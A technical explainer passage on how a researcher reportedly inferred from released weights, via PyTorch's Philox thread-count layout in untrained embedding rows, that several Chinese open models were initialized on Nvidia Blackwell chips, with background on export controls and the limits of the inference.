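# How Will DePue identified Nvidia Blackwell hardware from released model weights

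## What DePue reported and the background needed to follow it

On November 12, 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads Unemployment Labs, published the organization's report *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. The report analyzes AI models that Chinese companies had released for anyone to download. DePue examined the numbers inside those models to infer which generation of Nvidia chip each company had used to create the model's starting values, the random numbers that fill a model before training.

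DePue's central claim is that six models released between April and November 2026 have patterns in their starting values that match Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The models are DeepSeek-V4-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from DeepSeek, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1-Pro from Moonshot AI, MiniMax-M3 from MiniMax, and Ling-3.1-flash from Ant Group. Earlier models from the same four companies match Hopper, the Nvidia generation before Blackwell. The two Kimi models share a starting point, and DePue thinks K3.1-Pro may be K3 with some further training, so the six models may amount to five independent cases.

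### The author, the publisher and the earlier accusations

DePue said in a podcast quoted by Analytics India Magazine that he dropped out of college and built startups before joining OpenAI. According to the magazine's profile, he was interested in hardware first and wrote no code until he was 17. One of his early projects, WebGPT, runs GPT models entirely in the Chrome browser. Briefly's *A star OpenAI engineer says he's starting a new team* reports that he trained ChatGPT models at OpenAI and then became a core contributor to Sora, the company's text-to-video model. After a long break, he returned to OpenAI to start a small team on what he called an "incredibly high-risk bet" on artificial superintelligence, according to Telecom Live's *OpenAI engineer who worked on Sora AI model*. He had left again by November 2026, according to PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026),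 a Polish news item on the findings that describes him as a former employee.

Descriptions of Unemployment Labs are brief. According to Owen's (2026) explainer for the website Pickuma, *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, TechCrunch calls it a nonprofit led by DePue. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* calls it "an independent research outfit". DePue's name is the only one on the report.

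DePue set out to test a suspicion that was about a year old. In December 2025 The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek was developing a model on smuggled Blackwell chips. The chips were installed in data centers in countries where Nvidia may sell them, then dismantled and shipped to China, according to the summary in Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). A senior Trump administration official later told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its newest model on Blackwell. The official also expected the company to remove technical traces of American chips before release, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. In July 2026 a White House official accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3, and Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, according to Stan's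 *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

None of these accusers published technical evidence, so outsiders could only judge how far to trust them. Developers' own disclosures often don't help either. In *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, found no recoverable public sign of the chips used to train more than 40 percent of the models it analyzed. There was also little research on whether outsiders can work out from a released model how its developer trained it. Course slides from the USC INK Lab, a research group at the University of Southern California, list this as an open question. Unlike the officials' evidence, DePue's is in files that anyone can download and search again.

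### Weights and their random starting values

A language model consists of a fixed series of calculations and the numbers used in them, called weights. The weights determine how the model turns input text into output text, and the developer stores them in grids of rows and columns. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights. An open-weight developer publishes all of them, as all four Chinese companies did with the models in question. DePue's method can't be applied to models whose weights are kept private.

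During training, the software feeds a batch of text to the model, measures the error in the model's predictions, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. It repeats this with new batches for weeks or months. Every weight needs a starting value before the first shift, and initialization is the step that sets those values.

Giving every weight the same starting value would severely limit the model. Suppose two units, the small calculators that make up a layer of the model, read the same inputs, and every weight into and out of them is 0.1. Both compute the same result and contribute equally to the error, so the training software corrects both by the same amount. They stay identical after this and every later step, so a layer of several thousand such units could do no more than a layer with one. Random starting values prevent this because each unit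 starts slightly different from the others, receives a different correction and can learn a different function.

Engineers usually draw a model's initial weights from a narrow bell curve around zero, because large values would make the signal grow out of control as it passes from layer to layer. Beyond that, they have little reason to care about individual values. Nobody would expect swapping two numbers in a block before training to make the model better or worse. The chip affects only which random number goes where, so a developer can leave a mark of the hardware in the weights without noticing.

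### Seeds and the generator

The random numbers come from a pseudorandom number generator, a procedure that turns one number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks patternless but follows entirely from the seed. A toy version multiplies the last number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 16. Starting from the seed 7, it always produces 6, 1, 8, 11, 10. Starting from 8, it produces 11, 10, 5, 12, 15. Real generators use far larger numbers and scramble them much more thoroughly, but they are just as repeatable.

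Engineers want this repeatability because, as Owen explains, it lets them rerun an experiment from the same point. It also means that someone without access to the company that made the model can regenerate every starting value in a block of weights, if they find the right seed and know the rest of the procedure.

DePue examined PyTorch, widely used software for building models, which uses a generator called Philox when it runs on a GPU. The toy generator has to produce its numbers in order because each depends on the one before. Philox can compute the billionth number directly from the seed and the number's place in the sequence, so hundreds of thousands of workers can each generate their own stretch of the sequence without waiting for the others.

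### How a GPU shares out the work

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that carries out many simple calculations at the same time. Nvidia first designed its GPUs for 3D graphics in video games, but this ability also made them essential for training AI (China Money Network, *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips*, 2026). Each GPU contains many identical processor cores, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors (SMs). A thread is a small series of calculations that runs on an SM.

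When PyTorch fills a large block of weights on the chips at issue here, it starts 2,048 threads for every SM, and the total is the thread count. It assigns the positions in the block to the threads in turn, so the assignment changes with the number of SMs. Given the same seed, two chips with different numbers of SMs generate the same random numbers but put most of them in different positions. The layout is the rule that determines which number goes in which position, and it depends on the thread count and the shape of the block.

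The analysis involves two generations of Nvidia chips, Hopper and Blackwell. Hopper includes the H200, the H800 and the SXM version of the H100 (a module for data-center servers), which all have 132 SMs. Blackwell includes the B200 and B300, with 148 SMs, and the GB200 and GB300, with 152. Blackwell chips need a US license for export to China, and Unemployment Labs knows of no report that the government has granted one.

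DePue assigns each model a thread count, and from that a chip family, so his method cannot distinguish chips with the same thread count. It cannot tell the H800 from the H100, for example, because both are Hopper chips with the same count. Companies could lawfully export the H800 to China for about a year, until the US government changed its thresholds in October 2023, whereas the H100 was never legally available there, as Gregory C. Allen explained in congressional testimony. DePue names the H800 for some of the older models only because their developers had disclosed it.

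### Three questions that press accounts ran together

The traces DePue found in the weights are direct evidence only of which chip created a model's starting values. Much of the coverage treated the result as also showing which chips did the training and whether anyone broke a rule.

Initialization is a brief first step, while training these models kept hundreds or thousands of chips busy for weeks or months, according to Unemployment Labs' estimates. A lab would ordinarily do both on the same machines, since the program that trains a model usually also sets its starting values. But it could set the starting values on one system and train on another, or train on a mixture of chips. DePue acknowledges this, writing that the fingerprint supports the inference that the models were trained on the hardware that initialized them "without proving" it. His estimates of the size of the training clusters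 explicitly assume that each model stayed on that hardware.

DePue's wording is sometimes imprecise. In his results table, he correctly lists the chip "the model was started on", but in the heading of his first finding he writes that the same six models "read as Blackwell-trained". Some of the press confusion probably began with that heading. Tom's Hardware wrote that he had strong evidence that companies had used the chips for training, and TechCrunch, as Owen points out, also wrote that the companies had trained the models on restricted hardware.

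Patterns in the weights can't establish whether anyone broke a rule, because that depends above all on where the chips were and how the company came to use them. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the US government has accused Moonshot of both buying Blackwell systems and renting time on foreign clouds. These are legally different acts, but the starting values would look the same in either case. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted by China Money Network, says export controls restrict where a company ships a chip but not who uses it, so a customer in Shenzhen could log in to a data center in Malaysia whose owner was complying fully.

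In late November 2026, Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back*, reported new US rules that will curb Chinese access to overseas data centers as well as to the chips themselves, but all six models had been released by then. Barmann's (2026) headline for *Leading Chinese AI Models Were Trained on Nvidia Chips* omits these distinctions and ends with "China Wasn't Supposed to Have". DePue writes that his findings do not establish where the chips were, how the companies got access to them or whether anyone violated export controls.

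### The steps of the analysis

Someone who wanted to carry out the analysis, or to check it, would proceed in this order:

1. Work out how the thread count of each chip decides which random number lands in which position of a block of weights.
2. Find weights that training has hardly changed, such as those reserved for words the model never met in training, because they still carry a trace of the starting values.
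3. Try a very large number of seeds and thread counts, and keep the combination that best reproduces the trace.
4. Test that combination, without adjusting it, on held-out weights that played no part in the search, and compare the strength of the match with what chance could produce over so many attempts.
5. Generate the starting values again on a physical Blackwell chip, and check whether an AMD chip in an unusual configuration could have produced them instead.
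6. Apply the method to models whose developers have disclosed their hardware, and count how often the reading agrees with the disclosure.
7. Decide what the chip that created the starting values implies about the chips that did the training, their location and the export rules.

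## How the number of GPU cores decides where each starting value lands

Owen explains the effect with a row of empty boxes and a team of writers, following a simplified example in DePue's report. Each writer has a fixed list of numbers that depends on the seed. Writer 1 copies the first number on their list into box 1, writer 2 does the same in box 2, and so on. Once the last writer has filled a box, writer 1 copies the second number on their list into the next empty one. In a team of 48, writer 1 fills boxes 1, 49 and 97 in the first three rounds. If the team shrinks to 40, writer 1 fills boxes 1, 41 and 81 instead. The lists haven't changed, but writer 1's second number has moved from box 49 to box 41.

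According to Owen, 6 percent of the values in the report's example stay in the same place after the switch. That share shrinks as the row gets longer. Only the first 40 boxes get the same numbers either way, because every writer is still on the first entry of the list. Forty boxes are about 6 percent of a row of 640, but about 0.6 percent of a row of 6,400.

On a GPU, each thread writes numbers from its own list into positions in a block of weights. Predicting which number lands in which position requires knowing each thread's list and how many threads share the work.

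### What is on each thread's list

Salmon, Moraes and colleagues introduced Philox and other "counter-based" generators in *Parallel Random Numbers* (2011). These generators produce number N by scrambling N itself, so they can jump to any place in the sequence. The team worked at D. E. Shaw Research and first developed the idea for molecular simulations on a machine called Anton, according to the website of *Random123*, the software library that contains their generators.

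A toy version with two-digit counters shows how the scrambling can work. In this example, the key, which takes the place of the seed, is 3, and the counter starts at 41. Each round multiplies the first digit by 7, which here gives 28. The 8 becomes the new second digit. The new first digit is the sum of the 2, the old second digit and the key, so 2 + 1 + 3 = 6. (If a sum exceeds 9, only its last digit counts.) The first round therefore turns 41 into 68. A second round gives 52 and a third gives 85. The same three rounds turn 42 into 55, and 43 into 32. Because every round is reversible, two different counters never give the same result.

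Philox generates random numbers from a counter made of four 32-bit words, each a whole number between 0 and about 4.3 billion. In every round, it multiplies two of the words by fixed constants, splits each product into a high half and a low half, and mixes the high halves with the other two words and the key. PyTorch uses Philox4x32-10, a variant with ten rounds. After the last round, the four resulting words are the random numbers for that counter value.

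PyTorch uses the seed as the key. According to the *Generator* page of PyTorch's 2026 documentation, two of the counter's four words hold the thread's number and the other two hold a step count. Each time a thread adds 1 to the step count, it gets the next four numbers in its own list. In a source code comment, PyTorch's developers suggest thinking of the generator's whole output as one huge array, divided into partitions with one thread assigned to each.

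The seed, the thread number and the step count therefore determine every number. For a given seed, thread 5,000 gets the same list of numbers on an H100 as on a B200, and any other computer can calculate that list too.

### Turning even numbers into a bell curve

Philox's numbers are spread evenly, so a value near the top of the range is as likely as one in the middle. Starting weights usually follow a bell curve, so the software has to convert them. On Nvidia chips PyTorch leaves this to cuRAND, Nvidia's library for random numbers, which uses a method called the Box-Muller transform. After scaling two of Philox's numbers to lie between 0 and 1, it turns them, as u1 and u2, into two bell-curve values:

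z1 = √(−2 ln u1) × cos(2π u2)

z2 = √(−2 ln u1) × sin(2π u2)

PyTorch's code for Apple's GPUs contains the same formula written out in full. The formula works like choosing a random point on a sheet of paper. u2 gives the point's direction from the center, as a fraction of a full turn, and u1 determines its distance from the center. The point's two coordinates are the two bell-curve values.

For example, if u1 = 0.5 and u2 = 0.1, the distance is 1.177 and the direction is 36 degrees, so the values are 0.953 and 0.692. PyTorch then multiplies them by the width the developer chose for the curve. If the width is 0.02, the two weights start at 0.0191 and 0.0138. PyTorch then rounds each weight to the number format of the block.

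One Philox step supplies two such pairs, or four starting weights. Some developers draw starting values from a uniform distribution instead of a bell curve. PyTorch then skips the transform but assigns positions the same way, because both functions share the code that assigns them.

### How many threads PyTorch starts

A program that runs on a GPU is called a kernel. PyTorch's kernel for filling blocks of weights with random numbers is in the source file *DistributionTemplates.h*. A function in the same file, calc_execution_policy, sets the number of threads before the kernel starts.

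PyTorch starts threads in groups of 256. The function calculates how many groups would give every position in the block its own thread, which is the number of positions divided by 256, rounded up. It also calculates how many groups the chip's SMs can hold at once in total, then uses the smaller number.

For a large block, the chip's capacity limits the thread count, T. Each SM on these chips can hold 8 groups of 256 threads, so T is 2,048 times the number of SMs.

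| Chips | SMs | Thread count T |
|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

PyTorch reads the number of SMs and the limit of 2,048 from the chip while the program runs, so an engineer doesn't enter either number. The arrangement is meant to increase speed. PyTorch's developers write in a comment that, in their tests, this type of kernel moved data as fast as the chip allows.

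Other Nvidia products don't easily match these thread counts. Nvidia's recent consumer graphics cards, for instance, hold 1,536 threads per SM. None of them can match either Blackwell count, because a card would need 197⅓ SMs to reach 303,104 threads and 202⅔ to reach 311,296. AMD's MI300X can match both counts in an unusual configuration, so DePue had to consider it separately.

### Which thread fills which position

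The positions in a block are numbered from 0, along the first row, then the second, and so on. Thread t begins at position t. It takes one Philox step, which gives it four values, and writes them to positions t, t + T, t + 2T and t + 3T. It then takes another step and continues from t + 4T, repeating until it passes the end of the block. Programmers call this pattern a grid-stride loop.

Two formulas follow from the loop. They count a thread's numbers, or draws, from 0, so that draw 3 is the fourth number on its list. For position i:

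thread = i mod T (the remainder when i is divided by T)

draw = floor(i / T) (the result of the division, rounded down)

Modular, which makes competing AI software, has derived the same rule, though PyTorch's kernel doesn't contain it in this form. Modular's documentation page *random_normal* describes a function that copies PyTorch's assignment of numbers to positions, using the same formulas and the same calculation of T. The page also provides a rough check on the thread count of a real Blackwell chip. Modular's function takes only one Philox step per thread, so it can supply at most 4T values, and Modular gives this limit as about 1.2 million on a B200. That matches a thread count of 303,104, which gives a limit of 1,212,416, while Hopper's thread count would give about 1.1 million. The figure is too rounded to distinguish 148 SMs from 152.

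Take position 1,000,000. Dividing by 270,336 gives 3 with a remainder of 188,992, so on an H100 thread 188,992 fills this position with draw 3. On a B200 the remainder is 90,688, and on a GB200 it is 66,112. The draw is number 3 in all three cases, but it comes from three different threads with unrelated lists. The weight starts at a different value on each chip. Here are the thread and draw for several positions:

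| Position | 132 SMs | 148 SMs | 152 SMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | thread 100,000, draw 0 | thread 100,000, draw 0 | thread 100,000, draw 0 |
| 280,000 | thread 9,664, draw 1 | thread 280,000, draw 0 | thread 280,000, draw 0 |
| 305,000 | thread 34,664, draw 1 | thread 1,896, draw 1 | thread 305,000, draw 0 |
| 1,000,000 | thread 188,992, draw 3 | thread 90,688, draw 3 | thread 66,112, draw 3 |
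| 5,000,000 | thread 133,952, draw 18 | thread 150,336, draw 16 | thread 19,264, draw 16 |

By position 5,000,000 the draws differ as well, because Hopper has fewer threads and each has already drawn more values. Hopper uses draw 18 there, which, counting from zero, is the third value from the thread's fifth Philox step.

The number that thread 188,992 generates on draw 3 lands in position 1,000,000 on an H100, 1,098,304 on a B200 and 1,122,880 on a GB200. Its row and column in the published model depend on the shape of the block. In a block with 4,096 columns, it stays in the same column but moves from row 244 on the H100 to row 268 on the B200 or row 274 on the GB200. In a block with 5,000 columns, both its row and column change.

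A B200 uses threads 270,336 to 303,103, which don't exist on an H100. The H100's threads go further down their lists instead. In a large block, about 11 percent of the numbers a B200 writes therefore appear nowhere in the H100's version.

Looking at the weights alone doesn't reveal any of this, including the thread count. The two values from a Box-Muller pair land exactly T positions apart, but they are statistically independent, so knowing one doesn't help to predict the other. The pattern appears only once someone has the right seed and can regenerate the lists.

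### Positions and blocks that look the same on every chip

If the three chips start from the same point on the lists, they write the same numbers to the first 270,336 positions of a block, because every thread is still on draw 0 and position i belongs to thread i. These positions contain no information about the chip, but they can help test a seed, since the right seed reproduces them whatever the thread count.

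In the next 32,768 positions, Hopper's layout differs from Blackwell's, but the two Blackwell counts give the same layout, as the row for position 280,000 shows. From position 303,104 on, all three layouts differ. A number's position equals its draw times T, plus its thread, so changing T moves every number except those from draw 0. Two layouts can give a later position the same value only if two unrelated numbers happen to match, which rounding makes more common.

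The uninformative part of a large block is tiny. In a block with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it is the first 270,336 of 67,108,864 positions, or 0.4 percent.

A block with fewer positions than the thread count has no informative part. For a block of 512 rows and 512 columns, PyTorch needs 1,024 groups of 256 threads to give each of the 262,144 positions its own thread. All three chips can hold that many, so PyTorch starts the same number of threads on each, regardless of the SM count. A block of 300,000 positions is too big for a Hopper chip to fill in one round, but both types of Blackwell chip can, so it could show that a model began on Blackwell without showing which type.

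DePue's method works only if threads use more than the first of their four values, which requires a large tensor (a block of numbers). Large language models have tensors of this size. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 entries and 4,000 weights for each has 400 million weights in its vocabulary tensor alone, and a Hopper chip makes almost 1,500 passes to fill it. PyTorch's developers seem to have regarded smaller tensors as the normal case, since they write in a comment that for "common tensor sizes" each thread uses only the first of its four values.

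The positions in a block this large may not fit within 32-bit numbers. When they don't, PyTorch splits the block and fills the pieces one after another, numbering the positions from 0 in each piece. Before splitting the block, PyTorch also reserves a stretch of every thread's list for the whole block. It then reserves new stretches for the pieces and never uses the first. Anyone who regenerates such a block has to skip the unused stretch, or they will start at the wrong place on every list.

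### How one block affects the next

A model has many blocks, and PyTorch normally fills them one after another from the same seed. It records its position in the lists, called the offset, and moves it forward each time it fills a block. Otherwise, every block would start with the same numbers.

To get the size of the move in draws, PyTorch divides the number of positions by 4T, rounds up to a whole number of Philox steps, and multiplies by 4. For the block of 67,108,864 positions, this gives 252 draws on an H100, 224 on a B200 and 216 on a GB200. After ten such blocks, the next one begins at draw 2,520 on an H100, 2,240 on a B200 and 2,160 on a GB200.

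The starting points change the first part of the next block. Position 100,000 still belongs to thread 100,000 on every chip, but that thread is at a different place on its list on each chip. Even a small block, which has the same arrangement on all three chips, gets different numbers on each if a large block came before it. In principle, the starting point is a second record of the thread count, separate from the layout.

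The offset is weaker evidence of which chip was used, though, because different chips sometimes move it by the same amount when PyTorch rounds up to whole steps. A block with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns moves it by 64 draws on an H100 and by 56 on both types of Blackwell chip. Interpreting the offset also requires knowing the size and order of all the blocks that the GPU filled earlier, and a developer's published files may not contain that order. By default, PyTorch keeps one generator per device, according to its *GeneratorImpl.h*, so if a developer spreads a model over many GPUs, each GPU's offset depends on the blocks it has filled. A program that sets the seed again before each block resets the offset to zero, which removes this record.

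The layout within a large block has none of these problems, because two positions that share a thread are a multiple of T apart regardless of the offset.

### Whether PyTorch has changed the rule

Developers rarely say which version of PyTorch created a model's starting weights. If the rule for placing those values had changed between versions, the same chip could produce several different layouts, and someone searching for a match would have to try them all.

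PyTorch's way of filling blocks changed once, well before the models in question. It previously drew evenly spread numbers from a different generator, MTGP32. The developers replaced MTGP32 with Philox and the grid-stride loop in *Move THCTensor_(uniform) to ATen (#20292)*, and warned that the same seed would now give different numbers. They called this the first step of a larger plan. By version 1.8.0, the functions for evenly spread and bell-curve numbers both used the new kernel.

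PyTorch used the same formula for the thread count in versions 1.8.0 and 2.6.0. The evidence for 2.6.0 comes from *rng_prims.py*, where the developers rewrote the calculation in Python with the same groups of 256, SM count and limit on threads per SM. This evidence is slightly indirect, because they copied the calculation by hand from the original file, which could have changed afterwards. Modular's description suggests that the calculation hasn't changed in any way that matters here, since it gives the same rule for the B200, a chip much newer than version 1.8.0. The 2026 documentation also still describes one list per thread and an offset that carries over from one operation to the next.

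Large AI developers often modify PyTorch for their own use. A private change to this kernel would most likely prevent a match. It would be very unlikely to make one chip's layout look like another's, because the modified kernel would have to use exactly 2,048 times as many threads as the other chip has SMs.

### When the weights contain no core count

The weights record the number of SMs only if a GPU generated their starting values using PyTorch's rule or an exact copy of it. Many models don't meet this condition.

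The most common exception is a model whose starting weights are generated on a CPU, where PyTorch creates new models unless the programmer specifies a GPU. PyTorch's CPU generator is the Mersenne Twister, which produces one sequence in order, regardless of the number of SMs. According to the documentation, only PyTorch's generators for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, currently use Philox. Starting values generated on a CPU therefore contain no sign of Blackwell, even if the programmer then copies them to Blackwell chips for training.

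Using Philox on a GPU doesn't necessarily make the placement of values depend on the number of cores either. PyTorch's code for Apple's GPUs calculates each evenly spread number from the seed and the number's position, regardless of which thread does the calculation. An Apple chip with twice as many cores would fill the block faster but write the same values. JAX, Google's software for building models, does much the same by default. Its generator, Threefry, is another counter-based generator from Salmon's team and calculates each value from a key and the value's position in the array.

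The fingerprint therefore comes from how PyTorch uses Philox on Nvidia chips. Florida State University's *Random123*, a set of lecture slides on the library, favors giving each thread its own stream, which guarantees that the streams don't overlap and saves the programmer from managing ranges of the counter. It recommends dividing up the counter instead when a program has to give the same results with different numbers of threads. PyTorch gives each thread its own stream, so the same seed produces different models on different chips, which is at most a minor nuisance for most engineers.

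Chips from other manufacturers usually run different software for this step. Meituan, a Chinese company, says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", large clusters of chips designed only for AI. Unemployment Labs found no Nvidia fingerprint in the model's weights. This supports Meituan's account only slightly, because the search can also miss models trained on Nvidia hardware, for example if they were initialized on a CPU or with a seed that the search didn't include.

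A developer could also deliberately prevent a match by generating the starting weights on a CPU. Faking a match would take more work, but it is possible because the layout is only arithmetic. Someone with Blackwell chips could write a short program that assigns positions as if there were 270,336 threads, making the weights look as though they came from Hopper. Either way, the developer would have to know that the order of the starting values reveals the chip. If DeepSeek did try to remove the traces of American chips from its new model, as a US official had expected, it did not remove this one.

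## Finding weights that still carry their starting values

Training overwrites most of what PyTorch writes into a model at initialization, so recovering the layout requires finding weights that retain some trace of their starting values. According to Owen, DePue uses two kinds of trace. Some weights, such as those set aside for words that never appeared in training, still hold their starting values "almost exactly". The others have only what DePue calls a "weak but measurable relationship" to theirs.

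Someone who has the right seed can regenerate a row of starting weights and compare it, number by number, with a row that has barely changed. A few thousand numbers are plenty for this comparison. For the other weights, no single number is informative on its own, so a search has to combine evidence from a great many.

### Rows for words that never occur

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The input embedding is a table with one row of weights for each token. When token 500 appears, the model looks up row 500 and passes its weights to the first layer. According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, and a row in V4-Flash has 4,096 weights.

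Training moves each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much the error would change if the weight changed. A row that the model never looks up can't affect the error, so its gradient is exactly zero at every step.

The model has a second table, the prediction head, which also has one row per token. To predict the next token, the model combines its internal state, h, with each row to get a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The gradient for the row of token j is

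(p − y) × h

where p is the probability the model gave to token j, and y is 1 if token j was the right answer and 0 if it wasn't. For a token that never occurs, y is always 0, but p never quite reaches 0. The row therefore gets a push at every step, even though p starts at only about 1 in 128,000.

Even a push this small can move a weight about as far as a large one, because DeepSeek trained both tables with AdamW, an optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the weights) that divides each gradient by its typical recent size. AdamW adds a small constant to the divisor, which normally dampens the tiniest gradients, but DeepSeek set the constant to 10⁻²⁰, far too small to protect these rows. Only the input rows of unseen tokens avoid these updates, and no rows avoid them in models that use the same table for input and output.

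With DeepSeek's settings, even one appearance of a token changes its row enough that it no longer exactly matches its starting values. AdamW spreads the effect of a gradient over the steps that follow, moving each weight in the row by a total of about 5.8 times the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. At V4-Flash's peak rate of 0.00027, the total is about 0.0016, or 8 percent of a typical starting value if those values were around 0.02 in size. The row still closely resembles its start after one appearance, but after a few hundred in unrelated contexts, the changes outweigh the starting values.

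Most vocabularies contain some tokens that never appear in the training text. Developers reserve slots for special tokens they may need later, pad the table to a convenient size, and often build the vocabulary from different text than they use for training. Researchers first studied these tokens because they can make a model behave erratically. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), by Sander Land and Max Bartolo, showed how to find them from the weights alone. The output rows of unused tokens resemble each other because training pushes them all in much the same direction. In models with separate input and output tables, unusually small values in a token's input row are another clue. The same checks can produce a shortlist of rows to search for starting values.

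The rows for padding and reserved tokens are also useful because they are usually at the end of the table. The start of a block looks the same on every chip, so it can't help identify the hardware, but it covers only the first 66 rows of a table with 4,096 columns.

### Weight decay and the puzzle of exact survival

A zero gradient doesn't fully protect a row. Most developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step to keep the values from growing too large. In the standard version, which *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) takes as its starting point, each step shrinks a weight by the learning rate η times a decay coefficient λ. After N steps, the fraction of an untouched weight that remains is

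(1 − ηλ)^N ≈ e^(−ηλN)

With a learning rate of 0.0002, a decay coefficient of 0.1 and 500,000 steps, the fraction of the starting value that remains is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1/22,000. A weight that started at 0.02 would end up below 0.000001.

DeepSeek's report contains the figures needed for the same calculation on its own models:

| | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 32 trillion tokens | 33 trillion tokens |
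| Tokens per step, at most | 75.5 million | 94.4 million |
| Approximate steps | 424,000 | 350,000 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.00027 | 0.0002 |
| Decay coefficient | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| ηλN | 11.4 | 7.0 |
| Fraction remaining | 1/93,000 | 1/1,100 |

These results are rough because DeepSeek used smaller batches early on, which adds steps, and lower learning rates at the beginning and end, which reduces the shrinkage. Neither correction would be enough to preserve the starting values. The report gives a decay coefficient of 0.1 for AdamW, lists the embedding among the parts AdamW trains, and mentions no exemption from decay. By that description, no row of V4-Flash should have kept its starting values.

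The pattern within a row can still survive, because decay multiplies all its weights by the same factor. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), a study of how one model passes preferences to another through unrelated data, retrained some of the small public Pythia models and compared unused padding rows with their starting values. The rows differed only by weight decay's factor. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two rows have exactly the same pattern, was above 0.999999997. A search that measures correlation ignores such a factor, so it could still find a row that had only shrunk.

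But Owen's phrase "almost exactly" suggests that the weights kept more than their starting pattern. DePue's test of V4-Flash against AMD hardware also relies on tiny differences between individual values, which would be hard to see if weight decay had rescaled the rows by an unknown factor before DeepSeek rounded them for release.

The simplest explanation is that DeepSeek exempted the embedding from decay and left this out of its short list of settings. An exemption in V4 is plausible because DeepSeek dropped decay for the embedding and the prediction head in a later model, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), but the V4 report still suggests that decay applied to the embedding. Alternatively, the training program may update only the rows for tokens that occur in each batch, so rows for tokens that never occur would not decay.

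Rounding could also keep weight decay from changing a row if the program stores its weights only in BF16, a common 16-bit format. One step of decay in V4-Flash changes a weight by 0.0027 percent, but neighboring BF16 numbers are at least 0.39 percent apart, so the result rounds back to the old value at every step. DeepSeek mentions 32-bit master copies for at least some of V4's weights, and 32 bits are precise enough to record the shrinkage. Rounding is therefore a less likely explanation here, though it could apply to another developer's model.

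Someone may also have filled the rows late in training, in which case the trace would identify the chip used for that step, not the one used to initialize the model. Models sometimes contain parts of different ages. Unemployment Labs found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code is built on Hopper-era weights but has a small part that matches the B200 or B300.

The published files should at least show whether decay acted on the rows. If it did, and nothing blocked it, the values in V4-Flash's untouched rows will be tens of thousands of times smaller than any normal starting width.

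### Why ordinary weights may still resemble their start

A wide layer can change its behavior a lot while each of its weights changes very little. Suppose a unit adds up 10,000 inputs, each +1 or −1, using random starting weights of about 0.01. Most of the terms cancel, so a typical total is 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. To raise the total by 1 for a particular input, training can shift each weight by 0.0001, or 1 percent of its typical size, because shifts in the direction that increases the total all add up. With only 100 inputs and weights of about 0.1, the same increase requires shifts of 0.01, or 10 percent. In general, the relative change is 1/√n for n inputs.

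This argument covers a single training step, but a large language model goes through hundreds of thousands of them, and the changes accumulate. The argument is a reason to expect the weights of wide networks to keep some resemblance to their starting values, but it isn't enough to predict how much will remain at the end of training.

Training settings strongly affect how much a network retains of its starting weights. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained small image-recognition networks from random weights of different overall sizes and measured how much final accuracy still depended on that starting size. They first used SGD, the plainest optimizer, with a low learning rate and batches of 128 images. Every network learned its training images almost perfectly, but accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0 percent down to 58.6 percent depending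 on the size of the starting weights. Training for 5,000 passes through the data left the gap almost unchanged.

With the optimizers Adam, AdamW and Muon, the gap shrank to between 4.0 and 4.7 percentage points. Adam used no weight decay in this comparison, so decay can't be the main reason the gap shrank. SGD could also erase the starting size when used with a higher learning rate and a penalty on large weights, which reduced the gap to 0.3 points. Larger batches generally preserved the influence of the start for longer. Das and colleagues predict how quickly decay erases this influence by multiplying the decay coefficient by the sum of the learning rates over all steps. This product is the exponent in the calculation above.

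Their experiments concern the overall size of the starting weights, and a network could lose its original size of weights while keeping a trace of the individual values. Still, the results make such traces less likely in DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek used AdamW for some weights and Muon for most of the others, both with weight decay. Of its training choices, only the very large batches would help preserve the traces.

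Decay alone would shrink the starting value's contribution to an ordinary weight in V4-Flash to about 1/93,000 of its original size, hidden by the changes training had made since. A noticeably stronger resemblance to the starting values would mean that training had renewed the pattern. This can happen because the random starting values influence which units respond to which inputs, and training tends to build on those early differences. Some later changes then point in the same direction as the starting values, even after the original values have faded.

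Training can also remove the resemblance completely. *Bringing BNNs to Fast Event Processing* (2026) examines binary networks, whose weights can only be +1 or −1. In networks trained from random weights, scores for how often the final signs matched the starting signs were between 0.500 and 0.508, where 0.5 means chance. In networks that started from trained weights, most scores were between 0.73 and 0.88. Weights stay closer to a trained starting point than to a random one, which matters when comparing DePue's method with research on model ancestry.

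### The smiley face in the digit classifier

In July 2026, four months before his report, DePue had shown that a starting pattern can survive training in a small network. He used a smiley face and a photo as the starting weights of a digit classifier, instead of random numbers. Both pictures were still visible after training, except when he used AdamW with high weight decay.

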